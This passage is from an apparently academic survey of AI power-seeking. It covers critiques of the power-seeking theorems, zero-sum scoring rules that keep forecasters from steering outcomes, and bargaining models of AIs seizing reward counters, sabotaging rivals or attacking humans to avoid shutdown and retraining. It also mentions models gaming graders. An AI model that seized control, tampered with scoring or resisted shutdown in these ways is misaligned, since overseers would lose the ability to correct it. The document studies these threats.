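Freezing the human's policies may also make the conflict look more one-sided. The human learned them while the AI was moving at random, so it had no reason to stay out of the corridor, and it can't learn to do so later. Two agents that kept adapting to each other might avoid the trap, fight over the junction, or find ways to deter each other from trapping them. The human's POWER also differs from the POWER in the constant-sum theorem, because it measures how well an outdated policy does rather than how well the human could do with its best reply.

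Harris and simonsdsuo describe their evidence as anecdotal examples, not a systematic investigation. Results from a 31-cell maze don't show whether unrelated goals would produce the same conflict in a world with more room and more to do. POWER is also an average over possible goals, so the experiments show which positions would be useful to an AI, but not how often an AI with a particular goal would block the corridor. Tests of language models with rivals offer more evidence about whether AIs tend to act on such conflicts of incentives.

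### Objections to the power-seeking theorems

Critics of the theorems mostly attack the inference from what would be useful to agents to what they will do. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes the claim that power would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because Thorstad also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe must also show that agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity, whereas the theorem of Turner and colleagues is mainly about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

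This view can be true even if no catastrophe follows. An agent that takes another team's cloud credits has seized a resource, so part of Thorstad's criticism applies to a stronger claim. But the models usually showed restraint in the office-job tests, which suggests that the bank robbery example still applies.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the argument's reliance on counting states. If we replace the "switched off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, provided Dreamland is large enough. In each of its states the agent might, for instance, count sheep. Accepting this result means accepting that adding a Dreamland is an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. One could reply that a clever agent would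 see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but this reply rejects the counting that was used to show that most reward functions disfavour shutdown.

In Thorstad's other example, someone who would help an old lady across the street could instead rob, blackmail or murder her. Each extra crime adds more rearrangements of that person's values under which a crime is the best option, but doesn't make the person more likely to commit one. The comparison is fair up to a point. How likely an agent is to end up with bad values depends on how it acquired its values, and the theorems don't include a training process.

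To show that current systems understand such things, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence about how a model would behave, because the leading models in the specification-gaming tests could presumably also have explained what was wrong with logging invalid sales.

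Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, had already tried to bring training into the theory. They start from the premise that training rewards usually fit more than one goal. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that had learned to seek the coin would behave the same as one that had learned to reach the end. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

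Suppose a trained agent faces a situation unlike anything in its training, where it can either accept shutdown or carry on. Its goal favours shutdown, but there are n other states it could keep returning to. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any of these n states gives a new goal that favours carrying on. Training can't have ruled out the new goal, because the swap changes rewards only for states that never came up in training. So for every goal that favours shutdown, there are at least n that don't. If n is 9, at least nine-tenths of the goals that remain after training lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

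This result addresses the complaint that the theorems ignore training, but it assumes that the agent's goal is chosen at random from those that training did not rule out, which Thorstad disputes. The proof also requires that the agent learn a goal at all, that no reward be negative, and that the new situation lead to none of the states seen in training. Like the original theorems, it covers only one agent. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes a different assumption, that agents behave optimally, and finds similar tendencies in a range of imperfect decision-makers.

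Turner now has doubts more fundamental than those about optimality. A copy of the Stavrianos post on Turner's personal website opens with a warning that the post treats a reward function as specifying a goal, which Turner now considers a damaging misconception. In Turner's view, reward adjusts whatever computations produced the agent's behaviour, and the resulting agent need not want reward. Turner has made the same criticism of the original single-agent paper, but still regards the later results as informative about decision-makers that do care about outcomes.

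Turner's warning undermines the practice of inferring an agent's goals from the rewards it trained on, but it doesn't affect the proofs. The constant-sum theorem holds for any players with payoffs, however they came to have them. The warning probably matters more for some systems than for others. The late snapshot of o3 described in the introduction responded strongly to what it believed its grader rewarded, so training on reward can at least sometimes produce something close to the agent that the theorems assume.

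Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. Tarsney defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about, and proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer a strictly wider range. But real options often can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome is certain to succeed with the first option, but has a 5/6 chance with the second. An agent that wants just one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it with the first option and a 1/2 chance with the second. We can't say which option gives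 more power without knowing something about the agent's goals. Tarsney thinks this matters less for agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, which would suit almost any goal.

Tarsney considers it an open question how seeking power relates to taking it from others. Power in Tarsney's sense isn't always rivalrous. If friends ordering a pizza would each happily accept anyone else's suggestion, every one of them has absolute power over the toppings. When agents want different things and won't give way, Tarsney expects power to be at least partly rivalrous, because one agent can be sure of its outcome only if the others can't prevent it. Even then, taking power from another agent may not give the winner more options. Thorstad, drawing on work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, points out that an agent that disempowered humans would have fewer agents to interact with, and would lose whatever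 it could have done with them.

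## The view that competition can remove the incentive

When two agents split a fixed payment, each has an extra reason to seize control of anything that changes the split, because the other might do so first. But competition can also remove the incentive to seize control. If two agents are rewarded only for outperforming each other, neither gains from a change that helps both equally. Some researchers hope to use this to stop forecasting programs from steering the events they forecast.

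A performative prediction is a forecast that changes the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. When a video service predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service's forecast of a clear road sends drivers there, and the road fills up. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that if the outcome varies with the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will still be right after publication. Their result showed that the economist Oskar Morgenstern had been too pessimistic in 1928, when he concluded that published economic forecasts necessarily invalidate themselves.

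However, a forecaster may not want to publish that forecast, because there are two ways to become more accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call them learning, which means fitting forecasts to the world as it is, and steering, which means pushing the world towards something easier to forecast and is therefore a form of direct control.

### One forecaster and a choice

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a reward. It is strictly proper if a forecaster that can't affect the outcome expects a higher score from reporting exactly what it believes than from any other report. One such rule, the log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster that believes the chance of rain is 75% expects a score of 0.75 × ln 0.75 + 0.25 × ln 0.25 = −0.56 if it reports 75%, and −0.65 if it reports 90%.

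An honest forecaster expects a better score on events that are more predictable. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, its expected score is −0.69 for a coin toss, −0.56 for an event with a 75% chance and 0 for a certainty. If its forecasts affect events, it therefore has an incentive to make those events more predictable.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, calculates how much such a forecaster would exaggerate. In one model, the true probability of an event moves part of the way towards the forecast. If it starts at 60% and moves a quarter of the way, a forecaster penalized for squared error does best by reporting 65%, which pulls the true probability up to 61.25%. Audits that punish misreporting would shrink the exaggeration, but no penalty is large enough to eliminate it. Chan proposes paying a flat fee and relying on audits alone. That could work for a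 human expert on a salary, but Chan doesn't see how to impose an audit's penalty on an algorithm.

Better scoring rules help only in simple cases. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that if an event has two possible outcomes and the forecast has limited influence on it, some scoring rule makes the report with the highest expected score arbitrarily close to a forecast that remains accurate once made. No rule can guarantee this for events with more than two outcomes.

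Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each action the decision-maker might take. If the forecast affects the world only through the choice of action, it can't affect what would happen after a given action. But the forecaster can still influence which action the decision-maker takes, and Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that this influence alone can cause problems. In their example, which Hudson (2024) retells in *Joint Scoring Rules*, action 1 leads to a good outcome with probability 50% and action 2 with probability 25%. The decision-maker takes whichever action has the better forecast.

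If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes action 1 and the forecaster expects a log score of ln 0.5 = −0.69. Suppose it instead reports 20% for action 1 and the true 25% for action 2. The decision-maker then takes action 2, and the forecaster expects 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.56. The false report raises the forecaster's expected score by 0.13 and halves the decision-maker's chance of a good outcome. The forecaster isn't penalized for the false 20%, because nobody finds out what action 1 would have led to. Only its forecast for action 2 is tested, and that forecast is accurate, so its record shows no errors.

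Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can solve the problem for a single forecaster if the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, whether good or bad. An asymmetric rule could reward the forecaster in proportion to how good the outcome is, but someone would first have to assign a number to how good each outcome is. The decision-maker could also choose at random, giving every action some chance so that any forecast might be tested, but this would mean occasionally taking terrible actions.

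### Paying for the difference

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and pay each one for the difference between its score and the others':

score of forecaster i = s(i's forecast) − the average of s(each other forecaster's forecast)

Here s is an ordinary strictly proper, symmetric scoring rule, such as the log score, applied to the forecasts for the action the decision-maker took. The forecasters' scores always add up to zero.

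If both forecasters are honest about action 2 and one of them somehow gets the decision-maker to take it, both expect an ordinary score of −0.56 instead of −0.69. The difference between their expected scores is still 0, so the forecaster that influenced the decision gains nothing.

Adding a second forecaster would not be enough to remove the incentive. Suppose the decision-maker pays each forecaster its own log score and, for each action, believes the more favourable of the two forecasts. If both forecasters report 20% for action 1, the decision-maker takes action 2 and both expect a score of −0.56. A forecaster that switched to the true 50% would cause the decision-maker to take action 1, and would then expect −0.69. Neither gains by switching alone, so the false reports are a Nash equilibrium. If the decision-maker instead pays each forecaster its own score minus its rival's, both expect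 0 from the false reports. A forecaster that switches to the truth then expects a score of −0.69 against its rival's −0.92, a gain of 0.22, so the false reports are no longer an equilibrium.

Hudson's main theorem extends this result to any number of actions, outcomes and forecasters. It assumes that every forecaster knows the true odds and that the decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action. The proof runs roughly as follows:

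1. A forecaster that reports the truth about every action can't expect less than 0, because no rival can expect a better ordinary score than an honest forecaster does. The scores add up to zero, so in equilibrium every forecaster expects exactly 0.
2. Suppose some forecast makes an action look better than the best action really is, and the decision-maker takes that action. Another forecaster could report the truth about the same action without changing the decision, since the decision-maker listens only to the most favourable forecast. It would then expect more than 0, which contradicts step 1.
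3. Suppose instead that some forecaster underrates the best action. If another reported the truth about it, the decision-maker would take it, and the honest forecaster would again expect more than 0.
4. In equilibrium, then, every forecaster is honest about the best action, and the decision-maker takes it.

Forecasts for the rejected actions don't affect anyone's score, so the forecasters have no reason to misreport them and no strong reason to get them right. The decision-maker can strengthen the incentive to be accurate by sometimes choosing at random. With several forecasters, the random choice never has to include an action the decision-maker would refuse to take if it knew the true odds.

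The decision-maker can average the forecasts instead of believing the most favourable one, provided there are only two forecasters and it ranks uncertain prospects consistently. With three or more forecasters, there may be an equilibrium in which they all underrate the best action, because none of them alone can raise the average enough to get it chosen. Hudson's fix is to occasionally leave a randomly chosen forecaster out of the average.

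Another theorem shows that among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones can provide these incentives. This limits how far the result supports the view that competition removes the incentive for control, because most rivalry between agents isn't zero-sum in this exact sense. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are highly unlikely to arise by accident.

### Searching through many actions

If the list of actions is short, a forecaster can still influence how the decision maker carries out each one. Hudson imagines a professor who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant without specifying the dish. A forecaster could predict that the professor won't enjoy the meal at one restaurant, and that prediction could lead the professor to order something cheap there. A more detailed list prevents this but could contain an enormous number of options.

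The professor can deal with this by splitting the options into two halves, asking for forecasts about each, keeping the better half and repeating. With 1,024 options, this takes ten comparisons. Early forecasts can influence later ones, but Hudson proves that forecasters still have an incentive to be honest. A shortcut needs only one comparison. The professor first asks a forecaster, under an ordinary score, which option will win. The competing forecasters then compare that option with all the others as a group.

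### Two toy experiments

These theorems concern incentives, but a forecaster trained for accuracy may never discover that steering raises its score. Hudson lists several ways it could. A program might search through possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. It might learn from historical data, where its forecasts change nothing, and then behave unexpectedly once its forecasts affect outcomes. Or developers and customers might keep the forecasters with the best records, which could be the ones that steer, and ordinary economic competition would then encourage steering.

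In Hudson's experiments, small neural networks forecast events in a simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A simulated decision-maker chose somewhat randomly, favouring actions that were forecast to have good outcomes. Hudson deliberately made steering easy to learn by using training updates that accounted for how each network's forecasts affected the decision as well as how accurate they were.

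The first experiment compared ordinary training with two zero-sum versions. In one, the network competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, the experimenter randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two different forecasts, which competed. Ordinary training gave the most accurate forecasts for the action the decision-maker took. But its accuracy across all eight actions improved early on, then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Under both zero-sum versions, accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept rising.

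The second experiment started with networks that had already learned to steer. Competition between two different forecasts reduced the steering faster and further than competition with an identical copy, which worked about as well as training in which forecasts had no effect on the decision. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, the decision rule and the number of competitors.

Hudson made steering easy to learn, so the experiments are a demanding test of whether zero-sum training prevents it but a poor guide to how often larger models would learn to steer. Models that learn mainly from existing text pose another problem. In a comment on *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a forum post about the work, Hudson doubts that training only on data where predictions have no effect can produce incentives that generalize in the desired way.

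### What the rival contributes

A frozen copy of a forecaster can count as competition because the copy's score also varies with the difficulty of the question, so subtracting it removes the reward for choosing an easier one. Against an honest rival, a forecaster's zero-sum score measures how far it falls short of the best possible expected score on that question.

The same shortfall can also be estimated statistically from repeated outcomes. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) do this in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, after proving a general version of the impossibility result for one forecaster scored on one outcome at a time. Their method requires at least two observed outcomes for every action taken, so it works for a hospital that makes the same kind of decision every week but not for a government that makes a decision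 only once. A rival forecaster provides the comparison even for a one-time decision.

Boeken and colleagues also offer a remedy for decision-makers who can assign a value to each outcome. The decision-maker pays the forecaster according to the value of the outcome that occurs, plus a bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be smaller than the smallest difference in expected value between any two actions, so that no forecaster would steer towards a worse action to earn it.

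In many markets, predictions affect events even though nobody designed a contest between the forecasters. Schitter and Abriola (2025) model a prediction market as a game in which traders' forecasts influence the event they are betting on. They study how far the traders' best forecasts can then differ from the true probability.

### Competition between firms

In Hudson's contest, a forecaster can still steer the outcome but gains nothing by it. Competition in a market can work differently, by taking away a firm's ability to steer. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure that ability. Write z(u) for what user u does now, and z_f(u) for what the same user would do if the firm took action f, such as introducing a new ranking formula. Then

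performative power = the maximum over the firm's actions f of [the average over users u of the expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u)]

For example, suppose a video platform could get the average user to watch 12 more minutes of sport a day by changing its recommendations, and no other change it could make would have a larger effect. The platform's performative power over sports viewing is then 12 minutes a day. Calculating it doesn't require knowing the firm's goals, prices or competitors.

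Performative power also limits how much a firm can gain by steering. Hardt and colleagues compare a firm that chooses its model using existing data with one that also accounts for how users will react to the model. The second firm's advantage is at most 4 × L × P, where P is performative power and L measures how sharply the firm's loss changes when the data change. A firm with no performative power therefore gains nothing by accounting for users' reactions.

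To study the effect of competition, the paper uses a model in which people change their features to win a favourable decision, such as borrowers improving their credit scores. Borrowers will spend up to the value of the loan, minus the value of their next-best option, on improving their scores. A monopoly can therefore have a lot of power if its service is much better than the alternatives, but it has none if its customers have an equally good alternative. Its power is greatest when it can set different requirements for each person.

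Suppose that two banks offer identical loans and each accepts applicants whose credit scores are above some threshold. Applicants go to the bank with the lower threshold. In a symmetric equilibrium, both banks set the lowest threshold that doesn't lose them money. If one bank then raises its threshold, its applicants go to the other bank and don't change their behaviour. Neither bank can lower its threshold without losing money, so each has a performative power of exactly zero. Hardt and colleagues compare this to Bertrand competition, an economic model in which two sellers of identical goods are enough to push the price down to cost.

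Even with zero power, the two banks still influence applicants, who work to meet the threshold that the banks share, but neither bank can change applicants' behaviour further by acting alone. The result also depends on strong assumptions, including that customers switch immediately. In another model, customers choose among the firms at random and stay with their choice, so each of two firms has half of a monopoly's power and each of ten has a tenth. If firms collude, their combined power equals a monopoly's. Because free switching removes a firm's power, a firm that wants to steer its customers has a reason to make leaving difficult.

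### Several predictors at once

Performative power describes how far a firm could shift behaviour from its present state. Other work examines where several predictors end up as they keep retraining on data they all influence. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) illustrates the possible settings with banks. The banks may compete for the same customers, have separate customers who also pay attention to the other banks, or have completely isolated customers but want to use a common model.

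A set of models is performatively stable if no predictor could do better with a different model on the data that the whole set produces. Adhyyan Narang and colleagues proved in 2023 that retraining reaches such a set if the predictors' combined influence is small enough. Each predictor is assigned a number that grows with how strongly its data respond to changes in the models, and the square root of the sum of the squares must be below 1. This condition becomes harder to meet as predictors are added. For example, three predictors with 0.5 each satisfy it, at 0.87, but four don't, because the total reaches 1.

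*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes that condition. It requires only that each predictor use a no-regret learning method, one whose average loss in the long run is almost as low as that of the best single model in hindsight. Many standard training methods qualify. When every predictor uses such a method, the mixture of all the models they have used over time is approximately stable, however many predictors there are and however strongly they influence the data.

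This eases the concern about runaway feedback, but it doesn't remove the incentive to steer. Stability means that a model does at least as well as its alternatives on the data that actually arrived, not on the data those alternatives would have produced. Suppose a traffic service forecasts the chance of a jam on one road. If the forecast is above 50%, drivers avoid the road and there is no jam. Otherwise, there is a jam. A service that retrains only on the latest day alternates between forecasts of 0% and 100%, and is wrong every time. One that learns from its whole history settles close to 50%. Its forecast is still off by about 50 percentage points every day, but no fixed forecast would have done better on the days that occurred.

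In that example, nothing better was possible. In other cases, a predictor that anticipated people's reactions could do much better, and Farina and Perdomo cite examples in which the stable solution has the highest possible loss. Hardt and colleagues study competing firms that do anticipate reactions. They find that when customers choose among firms at random, a symmetric equilibrium approaches a stable point as the number of firms grows, because each firm has so little influence that it gains almost nothing by steering people. A few large predictors may still have a lot to gain from doing so.

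### What zero-sum pay leaves in place

Hudson's theorems assume that all the forecasters know the same things. A forecaster that knows more than its rival about a particular action has a reason to steer the decision-maker towards that action. Suppose both know that action 1 has a 60% chance of a good outcome. The better-informed forecaster also knows that action 2 has a 25% chance, but its rival believes and reports 50%. The decision-maker averages the forecasts. If the better-informed forecaster reports honestly, the averages are 60% and 37.5%, the decision-maker takes action 1, and both forecasters score 0. If the better-informed forecaster instead reports 10% for action 1, that action's average falls to 35%. The decision-maker then takes action 2, and the better-informed forecaster expects to beat its rival by 0.13.

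Hudson identifies the assumption that both forecasters have the same information as the main theoretical gap. The assumption matters less when both forecasts come from the same model, and the networks that produced different forecasts in the experiments didn't become dishonest. However, those differences came from switching off random parts of a network, so neither forecaster could plan around them. A forecaster that knew what its rival didn't know would have a more reliable opportunity to be dishonest.

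Zero-sum scoring can reward a forecaster for keeping its rival ignorant. Hudson's agents can only make forecasts, but an agent that could also act in the world might make an event depend on a coin toss that only it had seen. It would then expect a log score of 0, while its rival would expect −0.69. An ordinary log score would also reward the forecaster for making the event certain, whether or not anyone else knew the outcome, and zero-sum scoring removes that reward only if the rival knows the outcome too.

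The other assumption is that nobody can tamper with the scoring. Suppose the invented agent from the introduction, which earns a reward of 1 per step from its task, has a rival that does the same, with an expected total of 10 each. The agent can give up 3 units of reward to interfere with the reward counters while its rival keeps working.

| Effect of the interference | Gain if paid its own reward | Gain if paid the difference |
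|---|---|---|
| Both agents now earn 1.5 per step | 2 | −3 |
| Only the agent earns 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| The agent earns 1.5 and its rival earns nothing | 2 | 12 |
| The agent still earns 1 and its rival earns nothing | −3 | 7 |

The first row resembles steering towards an easier question, which helps both forecasters. An agent that receives the difference between its own reward and its rival's would lose by doing this. In the second row, the agent tampers only with its own counter, and competition doesn't change its incentive to do so. The last two rows involve sabotage. An agent that receives only its own reward would gain nothing extra by harming its rival, but one that receives the difference would gain a great deal.

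Adding more rivals reduces the gain from sabotaging any one of them. With ten rivals, cutting one rival's reward to zero lowers their average from 10 to 9, so the saboteur gains 1 point but gives up 3 to do it. But if all ten depend on the same data feed, corrupting it could ruin all their scores at once, and the net gain would still be 7. A decision-maker that wants to rely on competition therefore has to protect every forecaster's score and sources of information from the others.

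## The view that trade and deterrence make seizing control unprofitable

In the invented example from the introduction, the agent seizes the reward counter because seizing is worth 12 and the task only 10. Suppose another agent offers to cooperate, which would raise the first agent's reward for the task from 1 to 1.3 per step. The task would then be worth 1.3/(1 − 0.9) = 13, so the agent should leave the counter alone even if it is certain that seizing it would succeed. Unlike a guard, the partner doesn't need to be able to stop the attempt.

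A threat can have the same effect. If the other agents would retaliate against a seizure and reduce the agent's reward by 0.3 per step, the counter yields only 1.2 per step. Seizing it is then worth 12 − 3 = 9, which is less than the agent earns by working alone.

Both results depend on how the others react. If the partner kept cooperating after the seizure, the agent would collect 1.8 per step, and seizing would be worth 18 − 3 = 15. Both results also depend on the partnership lasting. If the agent knows that its partner will leave after ten steps, its best plan is to cooperate until then and seize the counter afterward, because delaying the seizure by one step is worth 1.3 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.1, slightly more than the 12 from seizing at once.

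### Why a deal usually exists

The general argument for expecting deals comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when both sides know that fighting will harm them. Whatever the outcome of a war, both sides would have done better to agree on that outcome beforehand and keep what the fighting destroyed.

Suppose two sides dispute something worth 1 in total. If they fight, side 1 wins all of it with probability p, and the fight costs the sides c₁ and c₂. Fighting is therefore worth p − c₁ to side 1 and 1 − p − c₂ to side 2. Now consider a peaceful split that gives x to side 1 and 1 − x to side 2. Side 1 prefers the split to fighting if x is greater than p − c₁. Side 2 prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c₂, which means that x is less than p + c₂. Both sides therefore prefer any split in the range

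p − c₁ < x < p + c₂

The width of this range is c₁ + c₂, so there is always some acceptable split as long as fighting costs something.

Suppose two agents both want the same 100 hours of processor time. Agent 1 has a 70% chance of winning a fight, but by fighting, agent 1 would lose the equivalent of 10 hours and agent 2 the equivalent of 15. Agent 1 can therefore expect 70 − 10 = 60 hours from a fight, and agent 2 can expect 30 − 15 = 15. Any split that gives agent 1 between 60 and 85 hours is better for both than fighting. POWER may be scarce in a constant-sum game, but this dispute isn't constant-sum, because a fight would use up the equivalent of 25 hours.

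The argument assumes that the agents can divide the hours as finely as they like and that neither enjoys gambling for its own sake. Agents that dislike risk would have splits acceptable to both even if fighting wasted nothing. The range of acceptable splits also moves with p, so an agent that is likely to win a fight can get most of the hours without one.

### How deals fail

If deals always exist, we have to explain why the sides in a war fail to reach one or keep it. Fearon considers three explanations: private information, promises that can't be enforced, and goods that can't be divided.

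Private information matters because each side may know things about its own strength that the other doesn't. If agent 1 puts its chance of winning at 90% and agent 2 puts its own at 70%, agent 1 will demand at least 80 hours and agent 2 at least 55, which add up to more than the hours available. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to bluff. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. The Japanese could not correct the Russians' mistake, because the Russians would not have believed claims about the quality of Japan's forces, and revealing the war plan would have made it less likely to work. Similarly, an agent that has found a hole in a rival's security can't prove it without prompting the rival to close the hole.

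Even a careful bargainer may accept some risk of a fight. Fearon proves that if one side makes a single final offer without knowing the other's costs of fighting, and its own costs are low enough, its best offer always carries some chance of war.

The second explanation applies even when both sides know everything. Two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. In the processor example, suppose agent 1 would win 90% of the time if it struck first and 50% if agent 2 did. Agent 1 now needs at least 80 hours to accept peace, but agent 2 will accept it only if agent 1 gets less than 65, so no split satisfies both. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to rule out peace by themselves. He thinks they more often narrow the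 range of splits both sides would accept and make other problems worse.

Promises also fail when one side is growing stronger. Suppose the two sides divide 1 unit in every period, with a discount factor of 0.9. A war would settle the division permanently, but each side would suffer a one-time loss of 1 unit. The rising side would have a 20% chance of winning now and an 80% chance from the next period onwards.

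- If the declining side attacks now, it expects 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7.
- If it waits, the most the rising side can give it now is the whole of the first unit. From then on, the rising side will demand as much as it can without provoking a war, which leaves the other side 0.1 per period. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.

So the declining side attacks, and the rising side expects only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. A permanent split of 75% to 25% would have been better for both, giving the declining side 7.5 and the rising side 2.5, but the rising side would have a strong incentive to break that agreement one period later. Fearon points out that the declining side fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, whether or not it fears an attack. The rising side can sometimes prevent the war by giving up some of the sources of its new strength.

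Fearon finds the third explanation, indivisible goods, the least convincing. Only one prince can sit on a throne, but rivals can usually compensate each other with money, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Two agents that want the same reward counter could also take turns, but each would have to hand it over when its turn ended, so the arrangement needs a binding promise.

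### Taking and trading

In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would by default have incentives to gather resources, preserve themselves and protect their goals. He called these the "basic AI drives". Others have argued that trade and cooperation are just as widely useful. J. Storrs Hall expected powerful AI systems to behave ethically in order to benefit from trade, and Mark Waser expected cooperation to make them ethical. Frank Tipler thought resources were so plentiful that such systems would leave people alone.

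*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) tests both sides of this argument with a model of a universe divided into regions. The agent acts in every region, its actions can use or produce resources, and it can spend resources from one region in another. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, but can extract more resources there than it uses and could do better elsewhere with the surplus, then every optimal plan involves extracting resources from that region. The same is true if the agent cares about the region a little, provided that it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

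In the paper's toy example, each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If the other regions have enough 0s to turn into 1s, the agent destroys every bit in the region it doesn't care about, except perhaps one. In the regions it cares about, it turns the bits into 1s or destroys them. Someone who lived in either kind of region and wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s probably wouldn't get it.

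Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that such an agent will trade only as long as trade gains it more than force or other means would. Waser's argument therefore works while trade is the easiest way to get resources from people, which they consider a reasonable assumption only if the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. They reply to Tipler that even if there is more energy elsewhere, an agent could use both that energy and Earth's. It would leave Earth alone only if it would lose more by taking Earth's resources than it would gain.

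This condition is hard to dispute, but we can't tell from the model how often it holds. The model's regions follow fixed rules and don't bargain or plan a defence. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model can include other agents only if the main agent already has some way to predict the results of its actions when those agents are present. How much the agent would lose by taking resources from a capable opponent is therefore an input to the model, and most of the disagreement is about the size of that loss.

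### Legal rights as a reason to cooperate

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose to make peace more valuable by allowing AI systems to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They consider systems of roughly human ability that plan strategically and have goals their owners don't share. Current law treats such a system as property. Its owner would want to replace it with one that served the owner's goals better, and the system would want to prevent that. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with illustrative payoffs, giving the humans' payoff first in each cell:

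| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

An attack here means an attempt to permanently disempower the other side, which for humans includes shutting down or retraining the AIs. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. The threat of legal penalties would do little more to deter the AIs, since they already expect to be shut down. A contract not to attack wouldn't help either, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

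Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce. For example, an AI might develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. In Salib and Goldstein's example of a sale, each party ends up with 3 if both keep their word and 1 if there is no deal. A single sale yields far less than either side could gain from an attack, but the parties can trade repeatedly, whereas an attack ends the relationship.

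The amount of trade needed to make peace the better choice depends on how patient the agent is. In the table, attacking a peaceful opponent yields 2,000 more than leaving it alone. If each exchange adds 3 and future gains aren't discounted, 667 exchanges make up the difference. With a discount factor of 0.99 per exchange, even an endless series of exchanges is worth only 300, so attacking is still better. With a factor of 0.999, the series is worth 3,000 and peace is better. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of agreements and enormous long-run gains, which would make peace attractive to much less patient agents.

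Fearon argues that repeated dealings can't keep the gunslingers from shooting each other, because a victim doesn't live to punish the killer in the next round. The argument from trade doesn't depend on punishment. If each gunslinger earns enough from doing business with the other, neither wants to shoot the other in the back. However, a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, since by the payoffs in the table it gets 1,000 if it attacks too and nothing if it doesn't. Mutual attack can therefore remain an equilibrium even when both sides would be better off at peace, so each side also needs some reason to expect peace from the other.

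Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful systems. They consider today's systems too weak to compete strategically with humans, and accept that a system able to overpower humanity reliably might need nothing from people. But they expect comparative advantage to give people something to sell for longer than many assume. Suppose an AI can design 100 circuits or inspect 10 buildings in an hour, while a person can design one circuit or inspect one building. The AI gives up ten circuits for each building it inspects, while the person gives up only one. Both therefore gain if the AI gives the person five circuits per inspection, even though the AI is better at both jobs.

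Comparative advantage guarantees that the agent gains more from trading with a person than from having no dealings with them, but not that it gains more than it would by taking the person's land, energy and computers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the agent will compare trading with taking. The AI in this example saves three minutes with each inspection it trades for, because an inspection would take it six minutes and the five circuits it gives in return take it three. Whether those savings are worth more than taking everything the person owns depends on how many inspections the AI needs and how hard the person would be to rob.

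### The option to leave Earth

Another way to make confrontation less attractive is to give the agent somewhere else to go. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, starts from a model in Saklakov (2026), *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. In Saklakov's model, an AI earns r per step, and there is a probability s at each step that humans will shut it down for good. The AI can instead pay a one-time cost C to take control, which always succeeds and ends the risk of shutdown. With discount factor γ, taking control pays if

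C < γr/(1 − γ) − r/(1 − γ(1 − s))

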